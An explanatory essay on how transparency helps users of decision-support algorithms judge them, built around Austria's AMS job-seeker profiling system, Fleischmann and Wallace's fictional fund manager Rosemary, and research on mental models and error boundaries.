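# How transparency helps users judge whether a decision-support algorithm is good, legal or ethical to use

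## Decision-support systems and why their users cannot see into them

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation to a person, who then makes or confirms the decision. Public bodies have built or bought such systems in several fields. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) mentions COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant in a United States court is to reoffend; GeoMatch, which advises officials on where to resettle refugees; and programs designed to classify job-seekers for employment services in the Netherlands, Germany and Austria. Banks have similar tools for loans, and hospitals have them for diagnoses.

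A fully automated system acts without a person checking first, as when a spam filter moves a message to the junk folder. A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, who has the authority to disagree with the system and is responsible for the result. This difference depends on working habits as well as design. A caseworker who confirms every recommendation without reading it has turned decision support into automation. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) notes that employment counsellors in Poland hardly ever changed the category a profiling system suggested.

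### Four parties and what each of them knows

From 2016 the Austrian public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a system to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. Its official name was the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS, "labour market opportunities assistance system"), but most writers call it the AMS algorithm. Like most decision-support systems, it involved four parties.

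The provider is the person or company that builds or supplies the system, here a firm called Synthesis GmbH. A provider knows the data, the calculation and the test results, but may know very little about the work the system is meant to support. Synthesis published a first concept paper in October 2018, and Allhutter and colleagues found nothing in it about how caseworkers would use the scores from day to day. The firm addressed this in a second paper in May 2019, after public oversight bodies had begun to question the AMS about it.

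The AMS was the client organisation, meaning that it commissioned the system and put it to use. It supplied the records, chose the time periods used to define successful employment, and decided what should follow from each result. A client organisation can do this without understanding the statistics. It also knows things that the provider doesn't need to know, such as how much money there is for training courses and who is pressing for savings.

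The user is the person who makes decisions with the system's help, in this case the AMS caseworker. Caseworkers meet the job-seeker, so they learn things that the model leaves out. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court in the dispute over AMAS, lists motivation, capacity for self-help, addiction, debts and housing among the factors that the calculation ignored. Users typically lack the provider's knowledge of how the score is calculated and how often it is wrong.

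The affected person is the person the user decides about, here the job-seeker. Nobody is better placed to notice a wrong entry in the employment record, but affected persons tend to know only what the user tells them about the system. The president of the AMS expected caseworkers to tell clients which group the software suggested and which factors had weighed most. A caseworker who did not understand the score would therefore still have had to explain it to the client.

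These parties also want to know different things. Schmude and colleagues point out that an organisation that deploys a system may ask whether it informs its employees' decisions and cuts costs, while the people affected by those decisions may ask whether it discriminates against them. Users have reason to ask both, because their employer expects them to use the system and they deal with the affected people in person.

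### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when a user cannot tell how or why it reached its output. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity, according to their source, in systems that classify and rank people, such as those used for credit scoring and fraud detection.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company withholds its formula so that competitors cannot copy it, or an authority does so because it fears that people will learn to game the score. In these cases, someone knows how the system works and could disclose it.

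Another reason users cannot see into these systems is a lack of technical training. Publishing the complete code does not help a caseworker who has never learned to program. Training might help, or a colleague who can explain the code in ordinary language.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from the scale and mathematical form of models learned from data. Such a model may combine thousands of inputs through millions of numerical settings. No person chose these settings, and few of them mean anything on their own. According to a blog digest of the paper, *Burrell, J. (2016) ‘How the machine “thinks”’* (2026), people may not get reasons they can understand even when the code is transparent. A fully trained engineer with full access to the model can trace every calculation and still be unable to explain, in terms a loan applicant would recognise, why the answer was no.

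Even a simple system can be opaque to its users if its workings are kept secret. Suppose a lender's formula awards two points for each year in the current job and subtracts three for each missed payment, but the loan officer's screen shows only the total. An applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment scores 7, and so does an applicant with eight years and three missed payments. The loan officer, who has never seen the formula, cannot tell from the score which history produced it, notice that somebody entered a missed payment twice, or ask whether three points is a reasonable penalty. A single page showing the formula and the applicant's data would solve all three problems.

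### Transparency, explanation, interpretable model and proxy

Transparency means making facts about a system's purpose, data, rules, performance and role in the decision available to the people who need them. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of how a system works or why it produced a particular output. Either can exist without the other. A provider that publishes two hundred pages of documentation has been transparent, but it may not have explained anything to the caseworker with a client waiting. An organisation can also give a caseworker a clear explanation of one score while withholding the system's error rates.

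An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow its calculation directly. The lender's formula above is interpretable even if the lender keeps it secret, but transparency determines whether anyone gets the chance to follow it.

A proxy is an input or target that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. One input to the AMS algorithm described the regional labour market by comparing the number of people who registered as unemployed at an AMS office with the number who left for a job. Allhutter and colleagues warn that this figure can stand in for an area's long-standing disadvantages, and through them for the ethnic minorities who live there. The algorithm's target was also a proxy. Nobody can measure "good prospects" directly, so the AMS used a certain number of days in work within a certain number of months. The Austrian Ombudsman Board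 criticised the AMS for not making clear how and why it had chosen those periods.

### The AMS algorithm

AMAS used ten inputs, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof lists as age group, gender, group of states (for citizenship), education, health impairment, care obligations, occupational group, previous career, regional labour market and the length of the current case with the AMS. Most were coarse. Health impairment was either yes or no, and occupational group was either production or services. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, education had three levels, so caseworkers had to look elsewhere for details of a person's qualifications. Care obligations counted only for women. The president of the AMS defended this by saying that such obligations had minimal effect on men's job prospects.

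The calculation was a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. From the records of past job-seekers, whose later employment the AMS knew, the method works out a weight for every attribute. For a new job-seeker, the software adds up the weights that apply and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated chance of success. AMAS made two such estimates. The short-term estimate was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term estimate was the chance of at least 180 days within two years. Two cut-off points then sorted people into groups, to which the AMS attached different support:

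| Group | Rule | Support, as Allhutter and colleagues describe the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | Short-term chance of 66% or more | Less support, since these people would probably find work without further training |
| B, medium prospects | Everyone in neither A nor C | The main share of spending on training and other programmes |
| C, low prospects | Long-term chance of 25% or less | Less support from the AMS, and supervision by an external institution |

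As exceptions to this scheme, adults under 25 kept full support whatever their group. According to Schmude and colleagues, people with disabilities and people over 50 would also get extra measures regardless of their score.

The AMS justified the split by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of people in groups A and C. The regression could not confirm this because it estimated who would find work, not who would benefit from a course. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a later evaluation by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for people with medium ones. Moving money from the low-prospect group to the medium-prospect group, as the AMS had proposed, did not bring the expected gains in efficiency.

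Sources disagree about what being placed in group C would have meant for a job-seeker. Schmude and colleagues write that the AMS expected these people to need more support and would refer them to another facility, while Allhutter and colleagues write that they would get less support. PPC Land, reporting on a 2025 court ruling, says they could still have received 90 to 95 per cent of all measures, with only expensive specialised training excluded. The AMS may have softened the plan as criticism grew, or its critics and its lawyers may have described the same plan differently. The answer matters to a caseworker because it determines how much a wrong placement in group C harms the job-seeker.

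Caseworkers were supposed to confirm or correct every result. Under the AMS's internal guideline, they used the score as a starting point for a conversation with the job-seeker and had to record if the job-seeker saw his or her chances differently. According to PPC Land's account of the 2025 ruling, the software could not overwrite a caseworker's correction, caseworkers could read a computer-generated text about the reasons for a classification, and each regional office had an "AMAS representative" to check doubtful results for plausibility.

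Much about the system remained opaque, even though the model was interpretable, the caseworker had the last word, and some explanation was available. "The AMS algorithm" consisted of 96 regression models, which covered two estimates for each of four populations (people with a complete employment record, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background" and young adults) at each of twelve points in a case. Synthesis published an illustrative model and gave precision figures for nine selected populations. When Allhutter and colleagues wrote in 2020, neither the firm nor the AMS had disclosed where all the data came from, how the AMS defined "migration background", why it had divided people with incomplete records into three populations, or how precise the remaining models were. The two organisations also explained the cut-off points differently. Synthesis presented them as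 the result of a statistical optimisation, while the AMS later said that it had placed them so that errors would be concentrated in group B, where nobody would lose support because of a mistake.

Most of this opacity comes from non-disclosure, which the AMS could have fixed by publishing the missing information. Lack of training explains some of the rest, and the AMS did propose technical courses on precision and error rates. Allhutter and colleagues doubt that courses would have been enough, because a caseworker cannot tell which predictions are wrong. Full disclosure would not solve this last problem, because knowing that a weight fits hundreds of thousands of past cases on average does not tell a caseworker whether it fits a particular client.

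### What became of it

The AMS announced the system in October 2018, began testing it that November, and planned to make it compulsory for caseworkers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that decision and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court ruled that the system did not breach European data protection law, because caseworkers kept full authority to decide and could override its recommendation. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, so the authority could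 only file an extraordinary one.

The AMS no longer had the system when the court ruled, although Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, reads the ruling as support for the tool's "continued use". After the court victory, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, explained that the ban had covered storing the data as well as using the system. The AMS had therefore deleted everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros. Kopf added that the AMS would not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations. His comments appeared in a news agency report that the Austrian site VOL.AT carried as *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

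If the system had gone live as planned, a caseworker in January 2021 might have had a few minutes to confirm or correct a job-seeker's C rating. To do that responsibly, the caseworker would need to know whether the system predicts well, both on average and for people like this job-seeker. They would also need to know whether its use is lawful, which the Austrian courts took five years to work out, and whether it is right to use it at all, since a low estimate may deny someone the training that would have proved the estimate wrong.

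## The argument that users need transparency to judge a model

The Austrian caseworker who has to confirm or correct a C rating is in much the same position as Rosemary, an imaginary fund manager from a 1994 workshop on ethics in modelling. In *A Covenant with Transparency*, Fleischmann and Wallace (2005) used her story to argue that people who answer for decisions must be able to see how the models behind those decisions work.

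### Rosemary's choice

Rosemary has managed pension accounts for ten years, with growing success, and now runs the pension fund of a large car manufacturer. A year ago her employer bought an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to the facts a user enters. Each week she can type in the current economic indicators and get recommended actions. This week every indicator she has come to trust points to a long and serious fall in the stock market, so she wants to reduce the fund's shareholdings. The system recommends raising them to 90 per cent of the portfolio. She rechecks her figures, but the recommendation stays the same.

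Rosemary does not know the system's rules. She therefore can't tell whether it takes account of something she has overlooked, whether its reasoning is worse than her own, or whether it has malfunctioned. She has two options, and the market can go either way:

| | The system was right: shares rise | The system was wrong: shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | She gets no credit, since she only carried out its advice | She looks incompetent for following a flawed model |
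| **She overrules it** | The fund misses the gain, and she may lose her job | She looks like a risk-taker who happened to be right |

"Blame" is a strong word for the two outcomes in which the fund does well, since the worst she faces then is a grudging verdict on her work. But she can't show that she decided well in any of the four outcomes, because she has no reason she could give others for trusting or distrusting the recommendation. Other people will therefore judge her by what the market did.

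Fleischmann and Wallace attribute Rosemary's difficulty to the relationships among the parties. The pensioners deal with the company that manages their account, not with the model's builders. That company commissioned the model and wants Rosemary to use it, but the pensioners will blame her if they lose money. She is therefore responsible but lacks the information she needs to act responsibly. In response, Fleischmann and Wallace invoke a "reasonable person" rule from information ethics, which requires anyone who supplies information to supply enough for a reasonable person to make a decision.

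Even with a transparent system, Rosemary could study every rule, conclude on good grounds that the system was right, and still lose a large part of the fund, because transparency would not tell her what the market is going to do. But she could then explain her decision to her employer and the pensioners, and they could judge her on her reasons instead of on hindsight.

### The three covenants

The information systems scholar Richard Mason had earlier proposed that model-builders owe their clients two covenants. The covenant with reality requires a model to be faithful to the part of the world it represents, and the covenant with values requires it to be faithful to what the client cares about. Rosemary's system would breach the first if it ignored an important economic indicator, and the second if it favoured extreme risks, which are poorly suited to a pension fund.

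Rosemary has to take both promises on trust, because she cannot see whether the builders kept them. Fleischmann and Wallace therefore add a covenant with transparency, under which builders must open the model to the people who commission and use it. Rosemary could then compare the model's picture of the economy with her own. If the model includes a factor she had forgotten, she has a reason to change her mind, and if it leaves out data she knows is important, she has a reason to overrule it. She could also check whether she would accept its trade-off between risk and return for people living on a pension.

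A model can keep both of Mason's covenants, with reality and with values, and still be illegal or unethical to use, so users need to check more than whether it keeps them. The covenant with values binds the builder to the client's values, which may themselves be unethical. A model that faithfully carries out an employer's wish to save money at the expense of the people it serves would keep this covenant. Neither covenant covers the law. An accurate model that suits the client may still run on personal data that the client has no right to use.

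### Building a model that users can check

Fleischmann and Wallace suggest three ways to design for transparency. Builders should document the model thoroughly in plain English, so that outsiders can follow how it works. Teams that build large models already write documentation for one another, and the same work can serve users. Builders should also state the model's assumptions about reality and values in a form that others can test. If Rosemary's system assumed that share prices always recover within two years of a fall, she could quickly check that against market history. Finally, users should be able to inspect the model's individual elements and trace the links between them, for instance from a recommendation to the rule that produced it and then to the indicators that triggered the rule.

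Making a system transparent is different from making it easy to use. A screen that shows one large number and a green button is easy to use, but Rosemary can't learn anything about the calculation from it. According to the article, the two aims often conflict, because a convenient interface lets more people work with a model while knowing less about it.

One alternative to making models transparent is to train users. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, took this approach at the time. It called for members to improve public understanding of computing and to help people in their organisations learn the principles and limits of computer systems. Fleischmann and Wallace object that education alone puts the burden on users, who may have neither the inclination nor the ability to do a modeller's job. They add that if users had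 to learn everything modellers know, it would be hard to say why modellers were needed. Users can know less if a model is transparent, because they need to be able to check it but not to build one.

This argument is convincing for an expert system made of rules that somebody wrote down. It is less convincing for a model learned from data, where the opacity that Burrell traced to scale and mathematical form survives full disclosure. Documentation and testable assumptions would still help Rosemary with such a model, but seeing its individual settings would not. Users also need some education. A caseworker who reads that a model has a precision of 80 per cent must know that 80 per cent of the people the model put in a category really belonged there. This need is compatible with the article's objection, which is to education without transparency.

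### The argument in numbered steps

The argument combines claims about what is fair with claims about what happens when people receive information:

1. Users are responsible for the decisions they make with a system's help. (Moral)
2. It is fair to hold people responsible for a decision only if they were able to make an informed one. (Moral)
3. Disclosing facts about a system gives its users an understanding of it. (Empirical)
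4. Users who understand a system judge better whether, and when, to rely on it. (Empirical)
5. Therefore those who build a system owe its users disclosure. (Conclusion)

The moral claims alone would also allow the conclusion that nobody should hold Rosemary responsible. Her employer could announce that the software company answers for every recommendation and that she only has to press the button. That would be fairer to her than the present arrangement but worse for the pensioners, who would lose the one person with both the experience to spot a bad recommendation and a reason to look for one. Fleischmann and Wallace assume that users are the people most directly accountable for a model's errors, which is probably true in most workplaces.

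The case for disclosure therefore rests on the empirical claims. If disclosure doesn't help users understand the system, it may even harm them. Rosemary would have a thick manual but understand the system no better, and her employer could say that she had been warned. Researchers have since tested both claims in experiments, but the early evidence was inconclusive. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of how people interact with computers and robots and found no clear results on whether transparency benefits users, because so much depended on the context.

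Users who understand a model may still judge it badly. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that people usually judge a model from its description by asking whether its rules seem intuitively sensible. Yet machine learning is often valuable because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition. If Rosemary rejects every rule that looks odd to her, she will reject discoveries along with mistakes. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people who want to know why the rules are as they are need an account of how the model was developed as well as of the model itself. For Rosemary, that would mean knowing which years of market data the builders used, what they designed the model to optimise, and what they tried and abandoned.

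### Which facts each verdict needs

A demand for disclosure is too vague unless it specifies what to disclose. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define transparency as relevant and understandable information being available and accessible to a particular group of people, and sufficient for what they want to do with it. By this definition, the same document can make a system transparent to an auditor but not to a caseworker.

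For users, the purpose of transparency is to judge whether a model is good, legal or ethical to use, and each judgment requires different facts. The AMS algorithm illustrates what those facts would be.

| Verdict | Facts the user needs | Examples from the AMS algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Good | How often the system is wrong, and for whom | The precision of all 96 models, of which the provider gave figures for only nine populations |
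| Legal | Inputs, purpose, the human role in the decision, and outcomes by group | The use of gender and citizenship as inputs, how often caseworkers corrected a rating, and how many women and migrants the software put in group C |
| Ethical | The values built into the target, and who bears the harm | Why 90 days of work within seven months counted as success, and what support a person in group C would lose |

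Some facts matter to more than one judgment. A high error rate for older job-seekers, for example, makes the system a poor guide to their prospects and also bears on whether the AMS treated them fairly.

Very little in the table comes from the formula. The provider can report error rates on past data, but only the client organisation knows what it wants the score for and what a low score will lead to. Nobody knows how often caseworkers will correct ratings until they have used the system for a while. Fleischmann and Wallace place the duty of transparency on the builders. Based on the table, the client organisation seems to owe users at least as much transparency, and to have a duty to keep reporting after the system is in use.

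### What explanations achieve

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) argue in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* that advocates of transparency tend to define it by the results they hope for, such as informed choice, and say less about how an explanation would produce them. In an online experiment, the researchers gave participants different explanations of Facebook's News Feed, the algorithm that decides which posts a person sees, and asked what the participants believed about it. The explanations were general accounts of how the feed works, according to *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018), which summarises the study.

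All the explanations made participants more aware of how the system worked. They also helped participants decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct and how sensible and consistent its behaviour was.

These explanations helped users judge fairness and control more than they helped them judge whether the system was good. This fits the table, since a general description of a feed contains no error rates. The experiment also shows that "understanding" is too broad a word for the third step of the argument, because a person can learn that an algorithm ranks posts, and even how, without learning whether it ranks them well. The finding applies only partly to Rosemary. Facebook's readers were not making decisions about anybody else and had no clear standard for a correct feed, whereas she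 can at least find out later whether shares rose.

### Explanation, consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also defend the demand for explanation, starting from the affected person's informed consent. Someone who applies for a credit card lets a company process their personal data, based on some explanation of what the company will do. This consent is meaningful only if the applicant is competent to make the choice, makes it voluntarily and has a reasonable idea of what it involves. Systems that learn from data make the last condition hard to meet. The company can describe the system in general terms beforehand, but it often can't say which data will matter or what the software will infer from them.

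Kim and Routledge argue that a company that asks for consent to something it cannot fully describe is asking the applicant to trust it about the rest. The applicant has good reason to do so only if the company is prepared to account for itself afterwards, and its readiness to explain its decisions is the evidence of that. Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a system has harmed or wronged may demand a "remedial" explanation of what happened and why. People who have not been harmed may still ask for an "updating" explanation, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company with their data.

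Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card. In 2019 Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative attributed the result to the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank that ran the card with Apple, then said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think Hansson was entitled to more information, including which specific features had produced her result.

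Their argument concerns decisions that software makes with little or no human involvement, but the customer service representative's example shows why it matters for users too. The representative had to speak for the company to the person affected and could say only that the algorithm had decided. A company cannot keep a promise to explain its decisions if the employees who deal with customers know no more about those decisions than the customers do.

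The argument from consent applies to fewer cases than the argument from Rosemary's responsibility. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation has much less basis where consent is unnecessary or an organisation can justifiably act without it. Public authorities often act under a statute without asking for consent, and a job-seeker who depends on benefits cannot realistically refuse. A caseworker at such an authority is still responsible for the decision, so Fleischmann and Wallace's argument applies in full.

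In both arguments, explanation should support trust, but this reasoning risks being circular. Felzmann and colleagues suggest that people weigh what a provider tells them according to how trustworthy they already consider that provider. If so, a provider with a poor reputation may persuade nobody even if it publishes everything. Outside checks on the published figures would help to break the circle.

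### Seeing a system and being able to govern it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that transparency can achieve what its advocates expect. They set out ten limitations of this ideal, which sometimes rests on the assumption that seeing a system lets people know how it works and govern it. They also ask whether the demand to look inside the "black box" might be too modest, because it draws attention away from the wider conditions in which people build and use computer systems.

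Suppose Rosemary reads the documentation and finds that the builders tuned the system for investors who enjoy taking risks. She has learned something important, but she still cannot change the model, cancel the contract or stop her colleagues from following it on other accounts. Fleischmann and Wallace claim that transparency undermines the inequality of power between those who build models and those who use them. Here it would give her a better argument to take to her employer, who could ignore it. The problem might also lie outside the model. Full access to the AMS regressions would have shown a caseworker how the software arrived at a C rating, but not who was pressing the AMS for savings.

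One answer is to disclose more than the model. Hayes and colleagues include the setting in which an organisation uses an algorithm, as the words "of and concerning" in their title indicate. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) goes further, arguing that in high-stakes fields, with health care as its example, understanding a system's output may require an explanation of the social structures behind it. On this view, a caseworker should learn both how much the software deducts for a certain history and why people with that history have found it hard to get work.

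The worry about power applies only partly to Rosemary, because she can already overrule the system on her own account. She lacks a sound basis for deciding when to do so, and transparency might give her one. Beyond her own account, Ananny and Crawford are right that knowledge is not enough. The argument should therefore conclude that users need transparency, the authority to act on what they learn, and someone to whom they can report faults.

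### Whether the argument holds machines to a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think many calls for transparency are too demanding, since human beings are opaque too. People often misread their own motives and supply a plausible reason later. A loan officer, for example, may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and afterwards sincerely cite the applicant's income. Judges have to give reasons, yet a review that Zerilli and colleagues cite found that prejudicial publicity affects them much as it affects jurors. The science journalist Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

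Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to the demand to inspect a system's inner workings, which nobody makes of a judge. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that one can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. People explain one another's decisions in the last way. They say, for example, that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, and they don't ask about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want comparable explanations from algorithms, such as a statement of how heavily each factor weighed in the result. They also want audits, whose strictness should depend on the stakes of the decision and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

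In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill replies that equal transparency between humans and AI systems would not justify treating them the same. The hidden part of human decision-making varies little between people and has changed little over a very long time, so people know roughly how it goes wrong. Opaque AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals, and they change fast, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. This is a fair point about complex learned models, but it is weaker when applied to a simple regression such as the AMS algorithm. Hill also calls human opacity "safe". The record of human prejudice counts against that description, but his argument only needs human opacity to be safer than AI opacity.

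A simpler reply is to accept the single standard and apply it to Rosemary's case. The expert system acts as an adviser, so it should be compared with a human adviser. If a colleague told her to put 90 per cent of a pension fund into shares and refused to say why, she would not do it, and nobody would expect her to. She would ask which indicators he had relied on, what would change his mind and how his earlier predictions had turned out. Her system gives her none of this information, so it falls short of the human standard too. Most of what Fleischmann and Wallace ask for would only bring it up to that standard. The exception is access to the model's individual elements, which goes beyond what a colleague could offer and is worth having only when those elements mean something to the user.

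We may even have reason to ask more of the system than of the colleague. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can dismiss or fine an algorithm for its mistakes, and reply that machines don't need such incentives to behave well. That may be a good answer where software decides alone, but in decision support the penalty falls on the user. Rosemary would share the blame with a colleague who gave her bad advice, but she can't share it with software.

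## What a mental model is and how its accuracy is measured

To test whether disclosure helps users understand a system, researchers must first define understanding. Those who study how people use computers usually describe it as a mental model, an internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what the system will do and to explain what it did. Rosemary has a mental model of her expert system although she has never seen its rules. It may be little more than "I type in the indicators and it tells me what to buy".

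### Where the idea comes from

Brewer notes in *Models in Science and Mental Models in Scientists and Nonscientists* that psychologists use the term "mental model" in at least two somewhat different ways. One usage goes back to a collection that Gentner and Stevens edited in 1983. Another comes from Philip Johnson-Laird, who published a book on mental models the same year.

Johnson-Laird's theory began as an account of how people understand what they hear or read. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, it holds that they build a small-scale model that matches the situation's structure as far as possible. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* illustrates this with two statements: A is left of B, and B is right of C. A reader may picture the row A, C, B, but C, A, B fits just as well. Someone who pictures only the first row will conclude that A is left of C,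 which the statements don't establish. A mental model can therefore contain more than the information used to build it. For example, a caseworker who reads that age and education lowered a client's score may picture age as the main cause, even if the text gave no weights.

In "Some Observations on Mental Models", his chapter in the Gentner and Stevens volume, Donald Norman distinguished the mental models people actually have from conceptual models, which experts devise to teach others about a system, as Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains. The documentation that Fleischmann and Wallace want from model-builders is a conceptual model, and what Rosemary remembers of it on a busy morning is her mental model. Norman thought mental models were incomplete and unstable. People forget details they have not used for a while, confuse similar devices, and keep superstitious habits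 because these take little effort.

### Knowing how a system behaves and how it works

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional from structural mental models. A person with a functional model knows how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while a person with a structural model also knows how and why it works. UC Irvine's course notes, *Mental models*, add that functional models are good for everyday use and structural models are good for when the system breaks down, but that structural models are hard to acquire from use alone.

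A functional model can be accurate without resembling the mechanism it models. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote about mental models decades before Johnson-Laird, used Lord Kelvin's tide predictor as an example. The machine forecast the tides with a crank and geared shafts, although nothing in it looked like the earth, the moon or the sea.

To judge whether a system is good, a user mainly needs to know how it behaves, especially where it goes wrong. Judging whether it is legal also requires some knowledge of its structure. For example, one version of the AMS software could deduct points for being a woman, and another for having worked part-time. If nearly all the part-time workers in an area are women, the two versions will produce almost the same ratings there, and a caseworker with a good functional model could predict both. The law may still treat them differently, because only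 the first uses gender as an input.

An ethical judgement requires knowledge of the structure too, especially of what the system's target stands for.

### What people believe when nobody tells them anything

Users who get no explanation of a system still form beliefs about it, which researchers call folk theories. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe these theories as informal and often incomplete, but with some potential predictive value. Folk theories are broader than mental models in the narrow sense because they may include ideas about what the system's builders want. One folk theory about social media is that the algorithm shows people whatever the platform wants them to see. This theory can explain any feed after the fact, but it does not help anyone predict the next post.

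People pick up folk theories from one another, often hold several competing ones, and tend to keep them despite contrary evidence. Kulesza and colleagues mention a study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether office workers were available. When the system's behaviour contradicted users' beliefs about it, they often tried to fit the evidence to those beliefs. This is a reason to inform users about a system when it is introduced rather than later.

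Caseworkers at an employment office might well believe that the computer wants to save money on older people. They would be right that age matters, since age group was an input to the AMS algorithm, but only the AMS could have had a motive. Caseworkers who did not separate the algorithm's use of age from the AMS's motive might reject a correct rating because they disliked the policy behind it.

### Sound explanations and complete ones

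An explanation can give users a poor mental model by being false or by leaving too much out. Kulesza and colleagues described these two flaws with terms borrowed from logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Suppose a C rating resulted from a job-seeker's age, education and health. A note that mentions only her age is sound but incomplete, while one that lists all ten inputs as counting equally is more complete but unsound.

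The researchers tested both qualities with a music recommender. Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were most similar, and took 20 more artists from them. It then chose songs by those artists with the help of 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper beside them. The explanations differed between four groups:

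| Group | Why the program chose this song | Coverage of the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Examples of the real decision trees | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness | Examples of the real decision trees | Five similar listeners |
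| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with a single feature | All 15 similar listeners, the certainty and the flow chart |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Participants also answered questions at the end. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

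The group with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. Soundness without completeness led to some of the worst mental models. Participants who saw the real trees studied them closely and looked at other material less often. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups named more of the features the program really used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). The flow chart seemed to help people understand the overall process, but hardly anyone mentioned the program's certainty.

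Each group had four or five people, so these differences are only suggestive. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, far longer than a caseworker can spend on one score.

At some point, all 17 participants assumed the program had information that it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs. This mistake matters in decision support because a caseworker who wrongly assumes that the AMS score already reflects a client's debts will not adjust the score for those debts.

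### The error boundary

Even a user who knows how a system works may not know when it will be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between a system's correct and incorrect outputs its error boundary. They write it as a function *f*, which takes a case *x* and the system's recommendation *h(x)* and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. The user's mental model, *m*, returns "true" for the cases in which the user trusts the system. The user follows an incorrect recommendation when *m* returns "true" and *f* returns "false", and overrules a correct one when *m* returns "false" and *f* returns "true". The two functions may also use different information, because the user may see different features of a case than the software does.

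Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people learn an error boundary. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along a production line, and an AI adviser called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. At these rates, accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge the objects for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

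Players learned, though not steadily. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and later made another mistake on a small red one. The player took about 45 rounds to conclude that colour made no difference.

Teams of a player and an AI earned more when the error boundary was simple, for example when the AI failed only on red squares rather than on red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible rules to consider.

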